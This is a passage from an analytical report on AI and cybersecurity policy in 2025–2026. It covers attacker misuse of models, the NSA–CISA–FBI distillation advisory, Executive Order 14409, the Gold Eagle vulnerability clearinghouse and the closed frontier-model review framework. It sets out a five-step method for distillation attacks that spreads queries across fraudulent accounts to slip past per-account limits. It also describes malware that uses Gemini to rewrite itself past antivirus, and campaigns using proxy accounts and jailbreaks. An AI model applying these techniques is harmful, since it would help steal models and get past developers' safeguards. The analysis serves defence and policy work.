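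Most users wanted help with preparation. About 69% of the accounts used the model to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 84% used it for some form of evasion. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The proportion of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second six. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. This supports the British warning that attackers now need less skill, though the evidence is a company's assessment of users it knew only through their prompts.

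Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the sample misses attackers whom Anthropic never noticed and those it banned too early to learn much about. One attacker may also have held several accounts. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They list growth in the number of attackers among their findings, but a sample selected this way can show only that the mix of attackers has changed.

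The method also partly creates the link between lateral movement and risk. An account that moves through a victim's network will usually score higher for harm because there is a real victim. The link would be more convincing if someone outside Anthropic had scored the accounts without seeing the list of techniques.

Even so, no victim could have produced this data. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, point out that attackers still use AI mostly on their own machines, where defenders can't see it. They work for Vectra, which sells detection software, but the observation is sound. A model's developer may see someone writing malware a week before the finished version reaches a bank.

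### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found

Other developers have published similar reports since February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI described how five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models. The groups mostly wanted help with research, translation and simple programming. Microsoft knew the groups from years of tracking their attacks, and OpenAI could see the accounts, so neither company could easily have matched the accounts to the groups on its own.

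OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, including influence operations and scams, since it began reporting. It found that attackers mainly added AI to old methods to work faster. That fairly described what OpenAI saw in 2025, but Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 a month later, and the models have improved a great deal since.

Google's November 2025 report described malware that sends requests to a language model while it runs. One experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, used Google's Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google could see those requests and disabled the accounts that sent them.

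Russian military hackers had already used another program in Google's report, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It got its commands from Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had described the malware in July. Google and OpenAI had no account to ban, because the attackers hadn't used their models.

These reports reach the shared catalogues. An ATT&CK entry on attackers' use of AI services, in a copy published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, cites Microsoft's February 2024 report and a February 2026 report from Google. But each company decides what to count and when to publish, so nobody can add their figures together or use them to compare how much attackers favour each model.

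### How a distillation attack works

Google's February 2026 report also dealt with distillation, as its title announces. Lawfare mentions an attack from Google's account that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. Ordinary distillation is a standard technique in which a developer trains a small, cheap model on the answers of a larger one. It becomes an attack when the larger model belongs to someone else, who has forbidden this use. The attack usually goes roughly as follows:

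1. The attacker chooses an ability to copy, such as writing software, and prepares a large number of questions that call for it.
2. It gets access to the other company's model, often through accounts with false details or through a reseller that hides who the customer is.
3. It divides the questions among many accounts, so that no single one looks too busy.
4. It collects the answers and throws away the bad ones.
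5. It trains its own model to answer the same questions in the same way.

Attackers copy the model without stealing its weights. The new model learns only what their questions bring out, so the copy is never exact. The most useful answers include the original model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads to a conclusion. This reasoning teaches the new model a method as well as a result, so developers often hide it.

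In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Fox News reports that Anthropic also expects models built from such exchanges to lack the safety guardrails of the originals. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A per-account limit would therefore have caught little unless Anthropic could also tell which accounts belonged together.

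OpenAI complained to Congress in the same month. Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to a House committee on China that April, quotes the company's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for copying American models. A week later, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about foreign campaigns that used proxy accounts and jailbreaks, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios promised that the administration would share information with companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare welcomed the speed of the response but called the specific actions underwhelming.

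### The joint advisory of September 2026

The most detailed official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which appeared on 8 September. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests:

| Company | Period | American models named | What the company allegedly wanted |
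|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training data for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and many others | Coding and mathematics, partly for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Versions of Claude, GPT-5 | Coding and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, versions of Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and coding for M2 |
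| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and agents for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to American models and hide where requests come from. The companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If one route failed, their software automatically switched to another.

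SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies matched these methods to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. They also listed four methods that ATLAS didn't yet cover, such as automatically removing identifying data from requests and choosing the cheapest route for each request. A developer that already uses ATLAS can compare the advisory with its own incidents fairly quickly.

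### How strong the evidence is

The agencies published their conclusions without the account records or intercepted messages that would let others check them. Some details in the advisory match what the companies had already disclosed. Anthropic had reported in February that MiniMax redirected its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release, and that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Both claims could have come from Anthropic alone, so their appearance in the advisory isn't independent confirmation.

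The agencies also say which models several Chinese companies trained and describe the companies' internal routing systems. An American developer would have trouble establishing these claims from its logs. Anthropic can see that someone is asking Claude thousands of programming questions, but not which Chinese model the answers later help to train or how the Chinese company compares the prices of its routes. The agencies don't say where each claim came from. The information may have come from foreign intelligence, though former employees or the companies' own technical papers could have supplied some of it.

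The dates in the list for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 for V3 and R1, which it released in December 2024 and January 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek could have used these for the new versions of V3 that it kept releasing through 2025, but even then the stated period must be wrong. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that anyone can download and use, so copying its answers needn't have involved unauthorised access.

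These look like careless drafting rather than signs that the whole accusation is false. They would matter more if the government used the same list to justify sanctions on a particular company.

The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement". Outsiders can't tell from the published volumes whether this is true. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the total. But a small amount of good reasoning data can have a large effect. DeepSeek showed that about 800,000 examples could give smaller models much of R1's reasoning ability. An outsider would need to see a model trained without the copied data to know how much it mattered.

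The advisory discusses DeepSeek at the greatest length, but in February Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to it, roughly 1% of the total, and more than 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek may have relied more on other American models, or the agencies may have concentrated on the best-known company.

The claim of government involvement is weaker still. The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government directed them. SecureWorld notes that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence that officials ordered or coordinated anything. If Anthropic's attribution is right, the espionage campaign of 2025 is a much clearer case of state hacking.

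### Detecting and frustrating the copiers

The agencies recommend that AI companies take three immediate actions. They should look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that go straight to maximum use or subscriptions that do far more work than one person could. They should quietly change the answers they give to suspected copiers. They should also exchange information with other developers, cloud providers and the services that resell access to several models.

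A company could make its answers less useful as training data by giving less reasoning or varying the style. The agencies advise against telling the customer, who could then switch accounts, but say companies should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. It is difficult to tell these customers apart because a large business, a university testing several models and a distillation attacker can all send huge numbers of similar questions.

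Suppose a developer has a million heavy users and 5,000 of them are copying its model. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 4,500 copiers and 9,950 honest customers. More than two thirds of the people receiving worse answers would have done nothing wrong, and none of them would know. The developer could reduce the harm by giving worse answers only when several independent signs point to copying, though it would then miss more copiers. The agencies also report that the copiers run quality checks to detect this defence, so it may work best on the least careful ones.

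Developers would detect more of these networks if they shared their data. Suppose a network sends 600 requests a day through one payment card to each of three developers, and each developer investigates at 1,000. None of them would investigate, although the combined total is 1,800. SecureWorld objects that competing developers have no established mechanism for sharing this data, and that the agencies didn't name anyone to run one or say what legal protection participants would need. This is slightly too pessimistic, since members of the Frontier Model Forum could share such warnings under its agreement. But the agreement doesn't cover the resellers, and the 2015 law excludes ordinary breaches of consumer terms, which could still worry the lawyers.

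The proposed AI-ISAC would be an obvious host for this exchange. It could include developers outside the Forum, cloud companies and perhaps the more reputable resellers, and government analysts could add what they know about the Chinese side. The agencies asked for such coordination more than a year after the Action Plan but didn't name a host, which suggests the centre was far from ready.

### The Chinese replies

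The Chinese government replied within a day. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese open models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears.

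The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies concede that it is a legitimate technique. But they object to false accounts, hidden locations and broken terms of use, which the ministry's statement doesn't address. Its comparison with American companies doesn't address them either, because the developers of open models generally give permission to build on them. The ministry's complaint about the legal basis is stronger, because breaking a company's terms of use isn't necessarily a crime, and the advisory is a warning to industry rather than an indictment that a court could test.

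The ministry had replied similarly in the summer, after American accusations that Moonshot AI had copied leading models to build Kimi K3. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, observes in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone does it. The two arguments are in tension, though both could be true if the ministry meant only that no one had broken any rules.

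Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published a threat report on misuse of its models that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic again named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers it accused of copying. This activity came before the advisory, so the report can't show whether the warning had any effect. If the agencies' dates are right, the copying continued to mid-2026 despite Anthropic's complaint in February.

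### The NSA and cryptography research

On 8 December 2026 the NSA said publicly that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" American AI companies' models, research and people, and that it was working with the companies on their defence (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The NSA didn't name a foreign service, a company or an incident. Companies can take the threat to their staff more seriously after such a warning, but they would need to receive details privately to do much about it.

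The NSA had another reason to speak. Two days earlier, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei names no sources and couldn't establish whether all three companies had paused.

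The day before that report, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers.

The NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, took this as a response to stories about a pause and possible restrictions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial and the reports may therefore both be accurate, since an agency could ask for a pause in one small field and sincerely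 believe it wasn't slowing technology down.

According to Reuters, the NSA is considering three rules: requiring security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work with AI, limiting how commercial users can search for weaknesses in encryption, and letting the agency see any significant code-breaking result first. There is a good case for some secrecy, because a foreign service that stole a method for breaking widely used encryption could read other countries' communications long before everyone had upgraded.

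Giving the NSA a first look is more troubling, because it would have a reason to delay fixing a weakness that helped it read foreign communications. VandeHei regards the government's involvement as smart and proactive, and in this case the NSA did warn the public, sooner than the companies had expected. But a company that expects a restriction whenever it reports a discovery may report later or more vaguely. Sharing the results with the government also gives hackers another place to steal them from. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that hackers had broken into an unclassified intelligence system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

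### Who sees an attack first

The developer is usually the first to see an attacker using its model. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 through accounts on its own service, and could warn organisations that might not have known about the intrusion. However, a developer sees little of what happens after the model's output leaves its servers, and it may not know whether any malware worked or who paid for the account.

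That early view covers a shrinking part of the problem, because many attackers now use open models or illegal resellers. A developer can't see how someone uses an open model on a private computer, and a reseller hides who the customer is. In these cases, the victim or a national response team will probably notice the attack first, as Ukraine's team did with PROMPTSTEAL. More or better reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wouldn't fill this gap.

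An intelligence agency is most likely to detect a threat before the developer does when a foreign service plans to steal from that developer. The agency might intercept an order to recruit an engineer or find a stolen file on a foreign server, neither of which would appear in the company's logs. There is no public example of the NSA preventing such a theft from a frontier developer, but this is weak evidence about whether it has happened, since both the agency and the developer would have good reasons to keep it secret.

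The NSA also needs the company's help to make sense of what it collects. An intercepted message might mention "the new checkpoint" or an employee's nickname, which only someone inside the company could interpret. The agency's AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, exists partly to have these conversations with companies. The NSA describes its work as "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry and others.

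In December 2026 the White House pushed regulators to encourage companies to share more information voluntarily, because officials worried that they didn't know enough about growing threats (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Asking through regulators is awkward, since many companies hesitate to share because a regulator might read the report. Companies would find the request easier to accept if they regularly got something useful back.

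The other weakness is that public warnings have been slow, even though CISA has called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Other companies read about GTG-1002 two months after Anthropic noticed it. The joint advisory came more than six months after Anthropic had described some of the same distillation methods. MiniMax, by comparison, had needed only a day to switch to a new model. Private warnings may well have been faster, but they would have helped only the companies that received them.

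## The United States executive order of June 2026 and what followed

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing rather than putting it on general sale, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Some observers dismissed the restricted release as publicity, though AI companies had been releasing models in stages since GPT-2 in 2019, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

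Finding flaws proved much easier than getting them fixed. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* reports that by July, software maintainers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws that Anthropic had reported. Its author, Katie Moussouris, helped write the international standards on disclosing and handling such flaws. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* gave a newer count from the security firm VulnCheck, with 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. If the two counts are comparable, the number of fixes more than doubled, but the share of reported flaws that had been fixed fell from about 6% to 4%.

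The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, led early calls with companies about the threat from Mythos and similar models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order doesn't name Mythos, but the lawyers Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) interpret its planned clearinghouse as a direct response to new models' ability to find flaws (*White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*).

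### What the order requires

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets short deadlines for nearly everything:

| Task | Deadline | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen national security and military systems | 30 days | Government |
| Issue CISA directives to civilian agencies, and help local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get defensive tools | 30 days | Agencies and infrastructure operators |
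| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | 30 days | Everyone who uses the repaired software |
| Look for existing grant money for AI tools that find flaws | 30 days | Developers of those tools |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 60 days | Government |
| Create a classified test of models' cyber abilities | 60 days | Possible victims of attacks |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable models | 60 days | Government and selected defenders |
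| Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to hack | None | Victims of hacking |

The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. It has to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and help write and distribute patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part.

The provisions on new models matter more to AI developers. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director, among others. A model qualifies if its cyber abilities pass a threshold on the classified benchmark. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that outsiders can't comment on the criteria as they usually can on a federal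 standard. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a published test would show foreign intelligence services which abilities worry the NSA and would let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", the organisations that get it early to improve their defences. The government and the developer choose these partners together. RUSI calls the government's earlier access a "preview before the preview". If the partners then have the model for a month, officials could see it about two months before the public does.

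The order requires government access to come with suitable protection for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, as well as safeguards against insiders and limits on use and disclosure. It leaves the details to the agencies. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked from an agency would have to rely on a contract or another law. Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the terms carefully before taking part.

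Finally, the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore can't use that section as the legal basis for a licence, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, such as export controls. Ropes & Gray adds that companies may feel obliged to join the voluntary scheme once most of their competitors have.

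### What AI companies get from it

The order's opening section includes a promise to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but no later section directs an agency to help developers guard their model weights. The order doesn't mention warnings from foreign intelligence, vetting of company staff or secure buildings. The gap is surprising because an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos Preview only two months earlier.

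AI companies do benefit indirectly. They use much of the same open-source software as banks and hospitals, so they benefit when someone fixes flaws in it. If the NSA shares its assessment of a model, the developer may learn that the model needs tighter security. The priority on prosecution also covers people who use AI to break into private systems, including those of AI companies.

The terms on confidentiality and insiders protect developers more directly, but mostly from a risk that the framework creates, because every agency that can use an unreleased model is another place where a spy could learn about it. The order doesn't specify whether the government gets a copy of the weights or can only send queries to the model. Query-only access would be much safer.

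### How Gold Eagle should handle a flaw

The administration launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) promised to find and patch flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. From officials' descriptions, a flaw should pass through roughly these steps:

1. Participants divide up the software they will scan, so that they don't all spend computing time on the same code. They will use Mythos and other closed models for this, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.
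2. A participant or an outside researcher reports a flaw. Gold Eagle's software helps check that it is real and removes duplicate reports.
3. If the report qualifies for coordinated disclosure, in which the software's maker gets a private warning and time to fix the flaw, it becomes a case in VINCE. This is a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
4. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center handle the disclosure.
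5. Engineers from industry and government decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes.
6. Gold Eagle sends information about the fix to agencies and companies, which then have to install it.

The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that, at the launch, administrators were still building a way to distribute information about flaws without leaking it.

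Officials have also described the system in different ways. At the launch, they presented VINCE as the place where reports enter Gold Eagle. A month later, CISA described Gold Eagle as a tool that screens reports before they become cases in VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The change may only be in wording, but a company reporting an urgent flaw needs to know where to send the report.

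The government hasn't named Gold Eagle's private members, saying only that they include open-source organisations and critical infrastructure companies. In *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), SC Media expected Anthropic to take part because the company had promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence. SC Media also notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make them.

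Little is known about its results either. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. The government doesn't appear to have published any figures since then on how many flaws Gold Eagle has received, confirmed or helped to fix. Moussouris had recommended measuring how quickly organisations patched flaws before and after the launch, because otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped.

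### What security experts doubt

Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scanning only among its members. Other researchers will continue to search whatever code they like and report flaws directly to its maintainers. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that nobody would see the clearinghouse as the first place to report a flaw, though people might go there when a flaw needed national coordination. He also thinks checking whether flaws are real has become less of a problem, because organisations have learned to use models like Mythos to filter out false alarms.

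The number of analysts may limit Gold Eagle more than its software does. Moussouris says that the CERT Coordination Center doesn't have enough funding for a programme of this size. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each week and the software correctly discards 700 as duplicates or mistakes. If the analysts can handle 200 a week, the queue grows by 100 a week. After ten weeks, 1,000 reports are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait five weeks. Ranking the reports well would get the worst flaws handled sooner, but the others would wait even longer.

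Delays matter more now because attackers can use AI to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security company Mandiant said in March 2026 that patches arrived, on average, seven days after attackers began exploiting the flaws. Even a perfect clearinghouse wouldn't close that gap if software makers were slow to write patches or customers slow to install them.

It is also hard to rank flaws for everyone at once. Suppose a hospital and a bank use the same software, and it has a flaw in the part that opens medical scans. The hospital should probably fix it tonight, but the bank never uses that feature and could wait. Luta Security argues that at least two of the four criteria CISA gave federal agencies for ranking patches depend on each organisation's own situation. A national list could still be a useful starting point, especially for a small water company that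 has nobody to make its own.

The most worrying objection is that Gold Eagle collects unpatched flaws in one place, so an intruder could get a list of ways into thousands of other organisations. CISA's record doesn't inspire much confidence. According to Luta Security, keys to the agency's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. Encrypting each report separately and deleting the technical details once a patch is out could reduce the danger, but the government hasn't explained how it will protect the reports.

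Several private groups launched similar projects at about the same time. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell sells fixes. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said there was "no need for the government to step in here". He would prefer to rebuild CISA, which Congress had already asked to do this work. Lorenc was more favourable, though his company runs one of the private projects and might see Gold Eagle as a rival. He hoped the efforts would work together.

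Critics think Gold Eagle could help most after a patch exists. Operators of power plants and hospitals often don't know that a flaw affects them, and they may be unable to update old industrial equipment. The government can tell them which flaws foreign hackers are likely to use, and how to limit the damage if they can't install the patch. This is a more modest role than the White House advertised, but it makes better use of what the government knows.

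### Why a company might not report a flaw

A company that reports a flaw in its own systems creates a record that it knew about the problem. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) relays a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that this record could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Ropes & Gray says someone could later obtain the information by subpoena. The risk is greatest when no fix exists, because the company must then admit to a weakness it can't yet remove. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*) that the government had given little detail about the legal protection for companies that report.

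Much of that protection would come from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A senior White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law's renewal. Congress has since extended the law only to 11 December 2026. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, suggests that the terms companies accept when they join Gold Eagle could provide some protection if the law lapses. A contract with the government could limit what agencies do with a report, but it would offer much less protection against a lawsuit from a customer who never signed it.

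The NSA has the same conflict of interest here as with weaknesses in encryption, because it may want to use a flaw for spying before anyone fixes it. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep for offensive operations, and *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that this process must change because AI is finding so many flaws. A software maker could reasonably ask for a promise that nobody at the NSA will exploit a flaw reported to Gold Eagle while the patch is being prepared. A clear public rule would help, because even a few distrustful companies could withhold the most valuable reports.

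### The framework agreed in August

On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, those present agreed to the voluntary framework that the order had called for. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so most of what is known about it comes from people familiar with the discussions.

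By their accounts, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials reportedly asked for versions as close to the finished product as possible. A group of officials, rather than a single agency, will run the review. CAISI's testing agreements already give the government access to some unreleased models, and it is unclear how those agreements relate to the framework.

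Reviewers should get a more realistic picture from a nearly finished model than from an early version, but they will also find problems later. If they discovered on day 25 that a model could break into power stations, the developer would have to change it within five days or delay a planned launch. The order allows developers to approach the government earlier in a model's development, which would be useful for the most capable models.

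During the review, submitted models stay in high-security environments that keep detailed logs of who uses them. Employees would reportedly have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff couldn't freely use the model while the government examined it. If that is right, the rule would address a weakness in many earlier proposals, which dealt with public release and ignored use inside the company. It would also be expensive for a developer that relies on its newest model to write code, so companies might be tempted to submit models late or argue that they aren't covered.

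The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. This makes some practical sense, since an American reviewer can't make a Chinese developer wait. But the review then doesn't cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most. American open-weight developers disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a month's review, but customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Some don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

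Smaller developers have a broader complaint about who wrote the rules. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, Nolan's source said. A company that knows the criteria can plan its next model around them and perhaps influence the choice of trusted partners, while a smaller competitor has to guess what the criteria are. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That is an exaggeration as long as companies can decline to take part and still release their models, but it could become accurate if large customers began to insist on the review.

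On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, 2026). They asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operating details, but accepted that some parts may have to remain secret. They argue that the government has gained early access to very powerful technology and could restrict the public's access to it, and that Congress needs to see the framework before writing its own rules. The signatories include the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive group Public Citizen, so the request has support from both sides of politics.

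The government could meet most of this request without revealing the benchmark. It could publish who reviews a model, how a developer can appeal, how it chooses trusted partners and what happens to the data afterwards, while keeping the test questions and the threshold secret. The published details would be of little help to a foreign hacker. Congresswoman Lori Trahan has gone further and co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight of frontier models to a civilian agency.

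### Who runs the work

The administration has spread its AI security work across many offices, and CISA, the agency with the most experience of civilian cyber defence, has lost influence and many staff. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The source also said the remaining staff, many of them experienced, no longer seemed free to work with industry as they once had.

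Under the order, CISA still has to issue directives to other agencies, help infrastructure operators get new tools and help run Gold Eagle. *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), by the security research company IANS, quotes Lisa Perdelwitz, a specialist who feared that the agency would build programmes that were "simply administratively complete" instead of effective. IANS expects that CISA may have to rely more on AI tools to make up for a lack of staff. These tools could sort bug reports reasonably well, but they can't easily replace an official whom a company's security chief already trusts.

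A practical reason for Treasury to lead Gold Eagle is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But the department has little experience coordinating the repair of software flaws. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and software makers have built up trust with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center over decades, and that Treasury has no such relationships. Lawfare reported a similar concern that the official leading the White House cyber office's response "lacks the expertise" for such a technical subject.

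On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. CISA had no visible role in it, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Five days earlier, six companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and independent audits, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

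A single point of contact would help a company that currently has to deal with the Treasury, the Pentagon, Commerce, Homeland Security and several White House offices. It would also make it harder for one agency to ask for a company's help while another was restricting its products. But CISA would have to warn a hospital or a power company about a dangerous new model. If the task force plans without CISA, the people who must carry out the plans may learn about the practical problems too late.

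### Whether to call AI critical infrastructure

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and finance, and agencies give them priority when allocating limited resources. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger federal AI rules, proposed adding AI to the list, with CISA leading on the sector's cybersecurity. The sector would include frontier models and their weights, safety testing systems, data centres, chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026).

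A designation would make several federal services available, often free of charge:

- help with responding to an incident and staying in operation during one
- cybersecurity software
- access to federal systems such as Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, which monitors networks for weaknesses
- threat intelligence tailored to the sector, in real time

Large developers would probably gain most from the intelligence, which is the hardest of these services to buy. The other services would be worth more to smaller developers and suppliers. A designation might also bring new duties, since Congress has already required critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents. Companies may dislike having to report, but the reports would give the government information that some victims now withhold.

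In the proposal, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that many other industries now depend on a small number of AI models, so one successful attack could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices at the same time. Data centres are also physical targets, and Iranian drones have already hit some of Amazon's. Kelly and Maksimov prefer CISA as the lead because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that affect several of them.

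Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects at least frontier models to get this status one day, but possibly through an existing sector such as information technology. The space and cloud industries have also asked for their own sectors. Hayden also predicts that agencies will fight over which of them leads, because Commerce and Treasury have become more prominent in AI policy under Trump.

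CISA's shortage of staff is a stronger objection than the number of existing sectors. A designation wouldn't add staff, and CISA already struggles to serve eight sectors, so it might offer a ninth little more than a mailing list and an annual meeting. Congress would have to provide money and people along with the designation. The breadth of the proposed sector is another problem, since chip factories and chatbot companies face different threats. It might be better to begin with frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights, because an attack there would do the most damage and CISA would have fewer companies to learn about.

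### When the government restricts a company it works with

On 12 June, ten days after the Trump administration signed an order that promised voluntary cooperation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instructed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The instruction covered those living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. According to RUSI, Anthropic suspended both models for every customer because it would have been difficult to work out whom it could still serve.

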